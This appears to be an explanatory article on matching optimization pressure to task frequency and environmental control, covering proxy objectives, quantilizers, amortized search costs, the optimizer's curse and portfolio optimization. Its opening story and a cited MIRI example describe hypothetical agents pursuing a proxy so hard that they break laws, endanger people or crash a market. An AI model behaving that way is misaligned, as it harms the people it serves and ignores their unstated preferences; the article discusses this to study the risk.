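# Matching optimization pressure to task frequency and control of the environment

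## What the question means

In the study of decisions and of artificial agents, to optimize usually means to search a set of options for the one that scores highest on a stated measure. An agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, can take the first option that is good enough or keep searching until it finds nothing better. How far to search is an old question in economics and in operations research, the mathematics of running organisations efficiently. It also matters in AI safety, because searching hard for a high score on an imperfect measure can produce results nobody wanted. One common-sense answer depends on how often the task recurs and how thoroughly people have arranged the setting in which it takes place.

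*Don't Over-Optimize Things* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) illustrates what can go wrong with a story. Alice, a busy executive, is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city, and she asks her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. She expects him to find out whether a taxi or a train is quicker. The taxi takes about 90 minutes and the train takes 100, including the wait and the travel at each end, so the taxi is faster. But Bob keeps looking. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, including getting to the helipad and getting in and out. A driver willing to ignore the speed limit could make the whole trip in 60. Having a speeding driver take Alice to the helipad would cut the helicopter option to 57 minutes, and having the helicopter pick her up from the nearest open land, with or without permission, would cut it to under 55. Eventually Bob considers clearing the street as a runway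 for a private jet, from which Alice and a skydiving instructor would jump onto the hotel roof.

Bob's plans are getting faster but worse for Alice, who doesn't want to spend thousands of dollars, break the law or risk her life, though she mentioned none of this. Journey time is Bob's *proxy objective*, the measurable score that an agent optimizes in place of what someone really wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this distinction: a true reward function r* expresses what the agent's designer prefers, and the agent maximizes a proxy r̂ that only approximates it. Bob's r̂ includes only journey time, which is one of many things in Alice's r*. The harder Bob tries to reduce journey time, the more her other preferences matter. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it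 becomes a target.

Bob's first two ideas, taxis and trains, were sensible. Cotton-Barratt points out that they come to mind because they are common, and that they are common because they are often good choices. The *base distribution* is the spread of actions that an ordinary, trusted actor would take in the same situation. For an assistant in Bob's position, taxis and trains make up most of it. Asking the other side to start the meeting late might account for some of the remainder, and the skydiving plan for practically none. These frequencies reflect a good deal of knowledge about price, law and safety that nobody wrote into Bob's instructions, and an agent that moves far from them loses the benefit of that knowledge.

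*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a choice was selected for a high score, measured by how far it differs from what ordinary behaviour would have produced. Taking the taxi because it is better than the train involves very little optimization pressure, while Bob's later plans involve a lot.

### Pressure is not effort

Pressure is different from *search effort*, which is the time, money or computation that an agent spends on finding an action. Suppose Bob settles on the taxi and then spends an hour checking the traffic, the firm's record and the hotel's address. The checking takes considerable effort but adds no pressure, because Alice still goes by taxi. Picking the best-scoring of a million plans is pressure, even if a computer does it quickly.

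Optimization pressure is easy to confuse with effort because the two can rise together. An agent that samples blindly from the base distribution needs on average 100 draws to get a result in the top 1%, and 200 to get one in the top 0.5%, so more pressure takes more effort. But in other cases, either can increase without the other.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which extra effort stops adding optimization pressure. The paper studies a common way of improving a language model's output, which is to draw n answers, score them all and keep the best. In its toy example, the model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. A handful of draws is almost certain to include the better output, and further draws change almost nothing. A million draws take a million times as much computation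 as one, but they select an output that the model would have given half the time with a single draw.

A commenter on the 2023 essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the opposite case by imagining two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same trivial effort, but the best possible world is a far more selected outcome. More realistically, an agent that looks up a highly tuned plan in a file exerts all the pressure that went into the plan, though it only has to open the file.

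Decisions often deserve more thought in unfamiliar situations. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a program to choose between reacting at once and stopping to plan. They designed it to plan when the situation is unfamiliar and its trained reactions are likely to be poor. People do something similar when they drive a familiar route with little thought but start deliberating when they get lost. This extra thought is compatible with less optimization pressure. For example, a surgeon who meets an unexpected finding may pause for a long time and then choose the most conventional course available.

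Writers use "pressure" in different senses. Some use it to mean effort, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) noted while separating the two ideas. Marklund and colleagues define it as a number, λ. Their agent weighs expected proxy reward, multiplied by λ, against its distance from a base distribution. When λ is near zero, the agent behaves almost as the base distribution would, and as λ grows, it moves closer to whatever scores highest on the proxy. The agent's departure from ordinary behaviour increases with λ, so the distinction between the two seldom matters, but the departure is more useful for comparing agents that work in different ways.

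### Counting pressure in bits

Rank every action in the base distribution by its score and let the agent choose only from the top fraction q, keeping the relative odds of the actions that remain. (An agent built to choose this way is a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced.) Each surviving action is now 1/q times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio gives the pressure:

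pressure = log₂(1/q) bits.

An agent that accepts every action has q = 1 and exerts no optimization pressure. Each bit of pressure halves the set of acceptable actions, so choosing from the better half is 1 bit, from the top 10% about 3.3 bits, from the top 1% about 6.6, and from the top millionth about 19.9.

The idea of measuring optimization in bits goes back at least to Yudkowsky, who asked how improbable it would be to do as well as the agent did if no optimizer were at work. He started by counting over all possible outcomes. By that standard even a taxi ride scores very high, since almost no random arrangement of matter carries an executive to the right hotel. Measured against what ordinary assistants do, the same ride scores close to zero, which is more useful when the worry is about strange plans. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explicitly replaces the count over all outcomes with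 a default probability distribution, and measures an outcome by the default probability of doing at least as well.

Keeping the best of n draws differs slightly from drawing at random from the top fraction, so its optimization pressure needs a different formula. Researchers had commonly calculated the average departure from the base distribution as ln(n) − (n−1)/n, in units of natural logarithms, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper limit. For a million plans, the formula gives about 18.5 bits. In their two-output model, the true figure never exceeds 1 bit, however large n is. This confirms that the measure depends on how much the selection changes the distribution, rather than on the work of making more draws.

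The measure has three weaknesses. First, it uses only the ranking of options, so it cannot distinguish a second-best plan that is nearly as good as the best from one that is barely better than the worst. Second, it depends on the base distribution, which can be hard to pin down. The same commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that finding a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that working out the right default was practically the whole problem. Third, it ranks plans by their proxy score, so a measurement of 20 bits shows that a plan was strongly selected, but not whether it was selected for something worth having.

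### The rule and four situations

The rule under examination is that optimization pressure should rise with how often a task repeats and how far people control the task's environment. In terms of the measure, the accepted fraction q should shrink as either increases.

The *repetition count*, n, is the number of times a chosen method will be used before it is replaced or becomes obsolete. It is a property of the method, so a delivery route worked out for one afternoon has n = 1, while a routing program that will run for a year may have an n in the hundreds of thousands. A *controlled environment* is a setting arranged so that the options, the dynamics, the feedback and the possible damage are known and bounded. Chess is a controlled environment, and a factory floor mostly is too.

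Since a task can be frequent or rare, and its setting controlled or not, there are four combinations.

| | Controlled | Uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Warehouse routing | Share trading |
| **Rare** | A chess final | A national emergency |

All day long, warehouse software decides the order in which a worker or robot collects goods from the shelves. The operator laid out the aisles, knows where everything is and can time each trip, and a bad route wastes a few minutes.

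Share trading is just as frequent, but no trader controls the market, and other people respond to what the trader does. Kahneman and Klein (2009) write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that public information is also unlikely to predict how a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect it. The damage is not limited as it would be in a warehouse, either. MIRI gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that does not care whether it causes a crash.

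Cotton-Barratt uses a chess final with a large cash prize as an example of when to optimize hard. Such a final may come once in a player's life, but the rules are fixed, the aim is clear, and the worst result on the board is a lost game.

A national emergency, such as the first weeks of an unknown epidemic, has neither feature. The government has not faced this emergency before, people disagree about what it should be trying to achieve, and some mistakes will be permanent. Kahneman and Klein describe a smaller case of the same predicament, in which firefighters are in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires gave them no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

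The rule is clear for the warehouse, which should search hard, and for the emergency, where the government should stay fairly close to measures that experienced people would recognise. It is less clear for the other two cases because, as stated, it doesn't specify how much control makes up for a lack of repetition, or whether repetition matters at all without control.

No single author seems to have stated the rule in this form. It is assembled from several literatures that don't all address the same question. The closest precedent is the conclusion of Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument about expert judgement. They agreed that skilled intuition needs a sufficiently regular environment and an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities. Those are close to the rule's two conditions, but Kahneman and Klein use them to decide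 when an expert can safely trust a snap judgement, which involves hardly any search. The conditions seem to support confidence in a method, and that confidence might justify searching hard or not searching at all.

Work on "mild optimization" in AI aims to limit optimization pressure by building agents that do a job without overdoing it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that asking for a good-enough result (satisficing) does not exclude extreme ways of getting one. Cotton-Barratt recommends a lot of optimization when the purpose is very clear, when options may differ enormously in value, or when the search only generates ideas that someone will review afterwards, but does not list repetition as a reason. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, which is about when training will produce a system that does its own searching, gives a reason to search more when tasks are not repeated. It argues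 that when most instances of a task are completely new, searching on the spot lets a system adjust to each one immediately. This argument is about performance and does not address what happens when the system is searching for the wrong thing.

The rule rests on four separate claims. First, an extensive search is easier to justify when its result will be used many times. Second, an agent that does the same task often will discover where its proxy objective misleads it. Third, an extreme choice can do only limited damage in an engineered setting, because the environment is controlled. Fourth, the agent must be able to tell which of the four situations it is in.

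## Spreading the cost of optimization over many uses

A warehouse operator who hires a programmer to improve the routing software pays once and then saves a little on every trip. *Amortization* means spreading the one-time cost of a solution over its later uses. It is the simplest reason to optimize frequent tasks harder than rare ones, and it applies even if the proxy objective is perfect.

How much the operator should spend depends on how quickly further spending stops helping. Suppose that spending x dollars on a method improves each use by

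G(1 − e^(−x/s)).

Here G is the most that any amount of spending could gain per use, and s sets how fast the gains run out: each further s dollars closes about 63% of the remaining gap. Over n uses, the net gain is nG(1 − e^(−x/s)) − x. This peaks where one more dollar of search brings in exactly one more dollar of improvement, at

x* = s · ln(nG/s).

If nG is less than s, even the first dollar costs more than it returns, and the best spending is zero. With G = $2 and s = $50, the results are:

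| Uses | Best spending | Spending per use | Improvement per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $69 | 69 cents | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | $184 | 18 cents | $1.95 |
| 10,000 | $300 | 3 cents | $1.995 |

Below 25 uses, the search is not worth starting. Above that, the best amount to spend grows only with the logarithm of the number of uses. Going from 100 uses to 10,000 multiplies the possible savings by 100 but the best amount to spend by little more than four.

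The logarithm comes from the assumption that returns fall off exponentially. If they fell off more slowly, with an improvement of Gx/(x + s) per use, the best spending would grow with the square root of n, from $50 at 100 uses to $950 at 10,000, which is much steeper but still far from proportional. The formula also assumes that the agent knows G and s and sets its budget in advance. A real agent has to estimate G and s, and it could stop as soon as an option passed some threshold. Because n and G appear only as a product, one decision with $200 at stake justifies as much search as a hundred decisions with $2 at stake in each.

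The x in the formula is search effort, not optimization pressure. Suppose each dollar buys one random draw from the base distribution of routing methods, and one method in 50 saves $2 a trip while the rest save nothing. The chance of finding a good method within x draws is then about 1 − e^(−x/50), which gives the curve above. Once the operator has a good method, further draws add nothing. The pressure therefore never exceeds log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, however many times the method will run. More uses justify more pressure only if rarer and better methods exist.

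### When the method stops working

The operator may plan on 10,000 uses and get far fewer, because someone moves the shelves or the stock changes. Suppose that after each use there is a probability h that the method stops giving any benefit. The expected number of useful runs out of n planned ones is

(1 − (1 − h)^n)/h.

With h = 1%, the expected number of uses is about 100 out of 10,000 planned, so the best amount to spend is $69 instead of $300. The expected number can never exceed 1/h. If h is 4%, it stays below 25, and in this example no spending is worthwhile however often the task recurs.

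Optimizing a frequent task is therefore more valuable when the environment is stable. For example, when changes depend on elapsed time rather than the number of uses, a method that lasts 100 days on average gets 100 uses if the task comes up daily, and 10,000 if it comes up a hundred times a day. Halving either the method's life or the task's frequency halves the number of uses. Control of the environment can make a method last longer, so it matters to the rule even before considering harm. A warehouse operator can leave the shelves where they are, but a share trader can't stop other traders from adapting.

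### Searching afresh or learning a mapping

The operator reuses one answer, whereas a neural network can spread the computation needed for search over tasks that are merely similar. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A *direct* optimizer searches afresh each time, like a chess program that works through possible moves and replies from the current position. An *amortized* optimizer learns a function from a large set of situations and successful solutions, then applies it to new situations. Training takes a lot of computation, but producing each later answer takes little.

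Direct search needs little besides the rules of the game and a lot of computation, but it struggles when there are very many possible states and actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent sees only part of the situation. Learned functions have done better in such settings, but they may need millions of examples and are unreliable on cases far from those examples. Some systems therefore combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo uses learned functions to suggest promising moves and to evaluate positions without playing them out, and searches what remains. *MeCo* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for teams of robots, with stored plans in place of a learned function. The system adapts the plan from a similar past task and calls a language model only if that fails. Millidge thinks people also combine search with learned functions.

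Millidge also argues that the two kinds of optimizer differ in safety. Given enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer should stay near the solutions in its training data, and more computation should only help it model them better. So its main danger is that it generalizes wrongly in an unfamiliar situation.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections. One pointed out that people can describe any system as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't guarantee safety. Others thought that networks might learn to search internally, or that people would build direct optimizers on top of them, as the early agent program AutoGPT already suggested. Another questioned whether anyone could predict how badly a network would generalize, since nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations it might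 meet. Another observed that developers of trial-and-error learning systems use extra computation largely to collect more experience, and that experience may eventually include the same unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find.

This last objection matters most for the rule. Training on the results of a hard search builds the optimization pressure into the learned function. For example, a developer can train a language model until its first answer scores well, instead of generating many answers each time and keeping the one that scores best. Each answer then takes less compute, but the proxy objective is the same. Amortization changes when an agent does its search, but doesn't in itself limit how far the result departs from ordinary behaviour.

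### Preparing before the question arrives

Amortization can also work over a short period, such as an afternoon of questions about one document. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematical problems into a context and a question. In the offline phase, a language model received only the context, predicted likely questions, and rewrote the context to include useful inferences. It then answered the actual question from the rewritten version with a much smaller reasoning budget.

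The researchers tried this on grade-school word problems and on problems from AIME, an American math competition. Preparation cut the tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) needed at question time about fivefold for the same accuracy. That figure excludes the tokens used in preparation. To account for them, Lin and colleagues generated more questions about each word problem. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in the single-question baseline.

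The 2.5-fold saving depends on Lin and colleagues' assumption that a token at question time costs ten times as much as one offline, because serving answers quickly is expensive. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, a prepared one takes 200, and the preparation takes 5,000. The preparation then pays for itself on the seventh question at equal prices, and on the first at the tenfold price.

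Preparation helped even when the questions were not identical. Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate how likely each question was given its context, sorted the word problems into five groups by this estimate, and found that preparation helped more when the questions were more predictable. An agent that faces a hundred unrelated questions about the same document may therefore gain less from preparation than the number of questions suggests.

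Preparation did not always help. With the largest reasoning budgets, the models did slightly better on the word problems without it, possibly because the extra notes were a distraction. OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. Preparation was also less cost-effective when there were few questions per context. In a programming test that scored agents on whether they changed the right files, preparation reduced token use by up to about 1.5 times at low budgets, but ordinary reasoning did better at high ones. The prepared agents tended to edit more files, which may have made them less precise.

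### Storing procedures

Much of the work from 2026 is about savings that last longer. Many language-model agents use *skills*, which are folders of instructions and supporting files for a recurring kind of job. The agent still has to read the instructions and work out each step every time. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, built a system called SkillCache to avoid this. It records one complete run, turns the mechanical steps into small programs, and leaves the model only the steps that need judgement. If an ordinary run costs m₀ tokens, a run with the compiled skill costs m, and compiling costs k, then compiling pays over N uses when

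N(m₀ − m) > k.

On 87 tasks, repeat runs used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, with about the same success rate. Compiling recovered its cost after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus, so it can save money even on tasks that are repeated only a few times.

The agent does need to have run the task once before compiling a skill for it, though. When it compiled a skill before any run, compiling and running the skill once took more tokens than an ordinary run on 58 of 84 tasks. The compiler often guessed details wrongly, and the agent had to recover. The main results also come from repeating an identical request. The savings held up when the inputs changed, but three compiled skills gave wrong answers because their programs contained a value copied from the original run.

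Skills that agents write for themselves can do much worse. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 12 tasks, such skills never recovered the tokens or money spent writing them, because runs with a skill used no fewer tokens and cost no less than runs without one (m₀ − m was not positive). The skills did save time, and made up for the time spent writing them after 9 to 14 reuses. Across the full benchmark, some models improved by a few points, but under one agent program DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 78% to 5% when it wrote skills before starting. The two teams used different tasks and models, so it is hard to isolate the cause of their different results. One plausible reason is that Ni and colleagues started from skills that people had written, and replayed the compiled programs before keeping them. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, sensibly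 recommends that any claim about cost state whether it includes preparation and how many future uses that preparation is spread over.

Stored skills also go out of date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that a change in the environment matters only when it breaks an assumption the skill depends on. The paper's system, SkillGuard, extracts and checks these assumptions. Knowing which assumption had failed raised the success rate of a single round of repair from 10% to 78%. The web agents in *SCAFFOLD* (2026) use a simpler method, withdrawing and relearning any skill that succeeds in less than 60% of its last 20 uses. The paper notes that this matters mainly on live websites, because the self-contained copies in its test environment change little and so have a lower h in the formula.

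A skill can also become outdated without causing a visible error, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns about instructions tied to a particular version of a code repository. The expected-uses formula doesn't account for this. It assigns a failed method zero value, but an agent that keeps using one may do worse than if it had never had it. Progress in AI also shortens the time a skill stays useful, and *Beyond Gain* (2026) recommends retiring a skill once the model can do the job without it.

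### When there is little to gain

Even when a task recurs often, optimization is worthwhile only if there is something to improve. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this by optimizing an agent's *harness*, the standing instructions that surround a language model. They divided the harness into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking itself and knowing when to stop. An automatic optimizer then used trial runs of the agent to write and test instructions for each part.

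On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent succeeded 64.2% of the time with an empty harness. Optimizing only the self-checking rules, with 32 trial runs, raised this to 76.1%. Optimizing any of the other three parts alone produced no significant gain. Dividing 64 runs equally among all four parts achieved almost nothing, because the optimizer needed about 16 runs to test and accept a single change, and with 16 runs for each part it accepted none. The spending formula uses a smooth curve, which has no minimum like this. Where there is a minimum, a small budget can be wasted, so it makes sense to spend either enough to exceed it or nothing.

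On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the optimizer found nothing worth adding. The part of the harness for self-checking rules stayed empty even when all 64 runs were devoted to it, and the score of 0.535 was not significantly different from the original 0.518. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the agent's mistakes in the household tasks, where it repeatedly made errors that a short general rule could prevent, such as retrying an action that had just failed or trying to take things from closed containers. They found no comparable pattern in the shopping tasks. For this kind of optimization, G on WebShop was close to zero, and running more shopping tasks would not raise it.

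The evidence is limited to one fairly small model and two benchmarks. The size of the gain is also uncertain. With 64 runs on ALFWorld instead of 32, the self-checking rules reached only 72.4% success, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

### The general theory

The spending formula is a simple case of a more general theory about agents with limited computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision from further thought, minus the cost of the thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this idea around 1990 to help programs decide which computations to perform. If Bob will book the taxi whatever he learns about the train, looking up the train's exact arrival time can't improve his decision, so it isn't worth even a little effort. If a method will be used n times, the improvement counts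 n times but the cost counts only once.

*Reflection and Action under Scarce Resources* (1989) applied the idea to preparation, recommending "offline musing, weighted by expected challenges", which is close to what Lin and colleagues later did with language models. The idea also applies within a single answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking by reasoning models as a failure to stop when more computation is no longer worthwhile.

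One difficulty is that estimating the value of a computation takes computation too, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, deal with this by evaluating whole programs instead of individual decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments it will face:

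l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**).

The maximum is over all programs l that the machine M can run, **E** is the set of possible environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected value of the outcome.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with an automatic mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The designer can choose among decision procedures that differ in quality, q, and running time, t. If each unit of time lowers utility by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct. The designer makes this choice once for all letters. In this model the letters always come from the same distribution, so the program never becomes obsolete.

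The value V measures how well the program performs, and the amortization formula also accounts for what it cost the designer to find it. At the best level of spending, each use falls short of the maximum improvement by s/n, which is 50 cents at 100 uses and half a cent at 10,000. As the number of uses grows, the method worth paying for approaches the best one available. Russell and Subramanian describe the opposite extreme, in which a designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation and bounded optimality reduces to finding the best deliberation for that decision.

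Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, applied similar reasoning to an agent that can accept a penalty to use a richer model of its surroundings. They showed that the decision to switch should depend on both the strength of the evidence against the current model and the penalty divided by the number of predictions still to come, so the same evidence can justify switching early in a task but not near the end. Small networks trained on the problem learned to behave this way. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so only when they reasoned before answering and the researchers had told them the expected gain.

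### If computation is cheap

The amortization argument holds only if search is expensive enough to ration, which is often doubtful for language-model agents. Ni and colleagues paid $67 to compile all 87 skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about 77 cents per skill. *SkillOps* (2026) estimates that one maintenance pass over a library of 2,000 skills costs about a quarter of a cent.

If s in the original example falls from $50 to 50 cents, a task with 10 uses, which previously justified no search, now justifies spending $1.84 on search and gets $1.95 of the possible $2 improvement per use. A task with 10,000 uses gets practically the full $2. Even a one-time task justifies spending 69 cents and gets $1.50. Frequency still matters, but far less than when search was expensive.

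Some of the time and effort that search requires doesn't fall as computation gets cheaper. A warehouse operator may have to time real trips, and a mail sorter has to decide before the next letter arrives. *IdleSpec* (2026) reports that on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, agents' tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the agents spent reasoning. The amortization argument still largely holds where search requires experiments, people's attention or waiting.

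When search requires only computation, an agent could optimize its response to a national emergency as thoroughly as it optimizes a warehouse route. The need to save computation would then give it little reason to stay close to measures that experienced people would recognise. The case for restraint would depend on the possibility that the agent is optimizing for the wrong thing, and on how much damage it could do before anyone found out.

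## What repetition teaches, and when it teaches nothing

An agent with the right objective can still choose badly if it misjudges its options. Suppose a warehouse operator tries several routing methods for an hour each and picks the fastest. That method may be the best, or it may have been tested during a quiet hour. The more methods the operator tries, the more likely it is that one got very lucky, so searching harder makes the winning result less trustworthy. Repetition can help by giving the operator more hours to compare.

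### The optimizer's curse

This problem is known as the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). The errors cancel out over all the options but not over the chosen ones, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

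In the simplest example, three options are all actually worth zero, and the agent estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. Because that option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the expected disappointment rises to about 2.

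The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced true values. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects a simulation error in their original figures. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by two, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the agent picks the best option 92% of the time.

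An agent that observes each option n times and averages the results reduces the variance of its error from σ² to σ²/n, provided the errors are independent. The standard deviation falls to σ/√n. With 100 observations of each option, the disappointment in the first example therefore falls from 0.85 to about 0.085. The agent also gets better at telling options apart. If neighbouring options differ by only a fifth of the standard deviation of one observation, rescaling the corrected figures gives:

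| Observations per option | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.11 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 92% |

This supports a link between repetition and optimization pressure. With normally distributed errors, an agent choosing among k equally good options overestimates its choice on average by at most

σ√(2 ln k / n).

Picking the best of k draws from the base distribution takes at most log₂ k bits of pressure, so the limit stays the same if n grows in proportion to log₂ k. Going from a thousand options to a million doubles log₂ k, and the agent needs a little over twice as many observations of each option to keep the overestimate the same. Because there are also a thousand times as many options, the total number of observations rises more than two-thousandfold. That may be feasible if the agent can test options in a simulation,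 or if it can also learn about similar options from each result.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of the options vary around a known average with variance τ². The agent should then move each estimate towards that average, keeping only this fraction of the difference:

τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

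If τ = σ, the fraction is one half after one observation and 0.9 after nine. An option that beats the average by 10 in one trial is probably about 5 better, whereas an option that beats it by an average of 10 over nine trials is probably about 9 better.

If the agent knows all the options equally well, the fraction is the same for each, so their order doesn't change and the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is that the estimate is too optimistic, not that the decision is bad. The agent should therefore expect less from its choice than the estimate suggests.

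The decision can change when the agent knows some options better than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds, calculated as the true number plus one die roll minus another. The label also gives the number of sides on the dice. One box has an estimate of 50 and one-sided dice, so it certainly holds 50 coins. The other nine have 20-sided dice and estimates from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, fewer than the box marked 50.

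The formula can prevent this mistake. The difference between two 20-sided dice has a variance of 66.5. If boxes typically hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the fraction is 27% and the chooser should expect about 49 coins in the box marked 60, so the certain 50 is better. But if nine independent estimates for the same box had averaged 60, the fraction would be 77% and the chooser could expect about 57 coins, so the uncertain box would be better.

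An agent that searches widely will usually know some options much better than others. Assistants have booked many taxis, so Bob's estimate for the taxi is fairly reliable, but his estimate for a helicopter landing on open land is mostly guesswork, and booking more taxis won't improve it. If he ranks plans by their raw estimates, he will tend to favour plans he doesn't understand, and this tendency gets stronger as he considers more of them.

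The remedy also requires the agent to know the average, τ and σ. Commenters on the same essay objected that it is often unclear what prior estimate to use, and that a bad one could hide old mistakes. Repetition helps with this even if the options are new each time, because the agent can compare its past predictions with what happened. A company that has built 50 factories knows roughly how far its forecasts tend to miss, while one building its first has to rely on other people's experience.

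Repetition also gives an agent a reason to try uncertain options. If a warehouse will use a routing method only once, a poorly understood method has to be worth using on that one occasion. If it could use the method thousands of times, a bad trial does little harm and a good one improves every later use. Another commenter recommended investigating the most promising uncertain options during planning, then penalizing any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

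### How much data is enough?

Investing is a hard test of whether an agent has enough data to optimize. An investor can divide money equally among the available assets, which requires no estimates. The investor can instead use the mean-variance method that Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, which finds the best trade-off between expected return and risk. With 25 assets, this method requires estimates of 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances.

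Small errors in these estimates can have enormous effects. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives the example of two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the money into it and −535% into the other, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. An error of this size is ordinary, because the difference between the two assets' annual returns has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. Even after eight years of data, the estimated average difference is typically off by about one point.

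*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal weights with 14 other methods on seven datasets. Many of those methods were designed to reduce the effect of estimation error. In the main tests, each method used the previous 120 months of returns to choose a portfolio, and the researchers recorded its return in the following month. No method was consistently better than equal weights on any of three measures: the *Sharpe ratio*, which is average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation; the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio; and the amount of trading required.

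In the draft's results for US industry sectors, mean-variance optimization achieved a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when it used the whole dataset in advance, but only 0.08 when it used past data alone. Equal weights achieved 0.19.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data mean-variance optimization needs. If the investor knows the variances and covariances but has to estimate the expected returns, optimizing does better on average once the number of months exceeds

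N/(S² − S₀²),

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₀ is that of equal weights. For the US stock market, they used 0.15 and 0.12. That gives about 3,000 months, or 250 years, for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. If the ratios were 0.40 and 0.20, a little over 200 months would be enough for 25 assets. The investor therefore needs more data when there are more quantities to estimate, and much less when the best portfolio is far better than the simple one.

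Trading more often does little to solve this problem. An asset's average growth rate over ten years depends only on its first and last prices, so a daily trader learns no more about it than a monthly one. A longer history gives more stable estimates, but old data may not reflect current conditions, as Gelmini and Uberti (2024) point out in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*.

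This limit applies to any task that gradually changes. Suppose the true value of an option moves randomly by a standard deviation of d between observations. If an agent averages its last m observations, the variance of its error is roughly

σ²/m + d²m/3.

The first term falls as m grows, but the second rises because the older observations are out of date. If d is a tenth of σ, the agent does best by averaging about 17 observations, and the resulting estimate is only as accurate as the average of nine observations of a fixed value. Repeating the task another thousand times wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

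The portfolio study drew a reply in 2010, which Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restate in *In Defense of Optimization*. They blame the poor results on naive forecasts, not optimization. Collins repeats one of their examples in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. In February 2009, the S&P 500 had returned −5.66% over the previous 60 months, compared with about 3% for bonds. An investor who expected this to continue would have had no reason to hold stocks, the riskier asset, but no sensible investor would have made that forecast.

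Kritzman and colleagues therefore used simpler forecasts. *In Defense of Optimisation*, a reader's notes on their paper, lists three: the same expected return for every asset, a fixed long-run premium for each asset's risk, and an average of all the data so far. With these forecasts, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights.

The two teams disagree less than they seem to. An optimizer that assumes the same return for every asset ignores recent returns, as equal weighting does, but still uses the variances and covariances, which are easier to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues found that a method of this kind, with a ban on negative holdings, had the best Sharpe ratios of the optimizing methods, though it didn't consistently beat equal weights. Both results suggest that an agent should optimize using the quantities it can measure well and leave the others near a sensible default.

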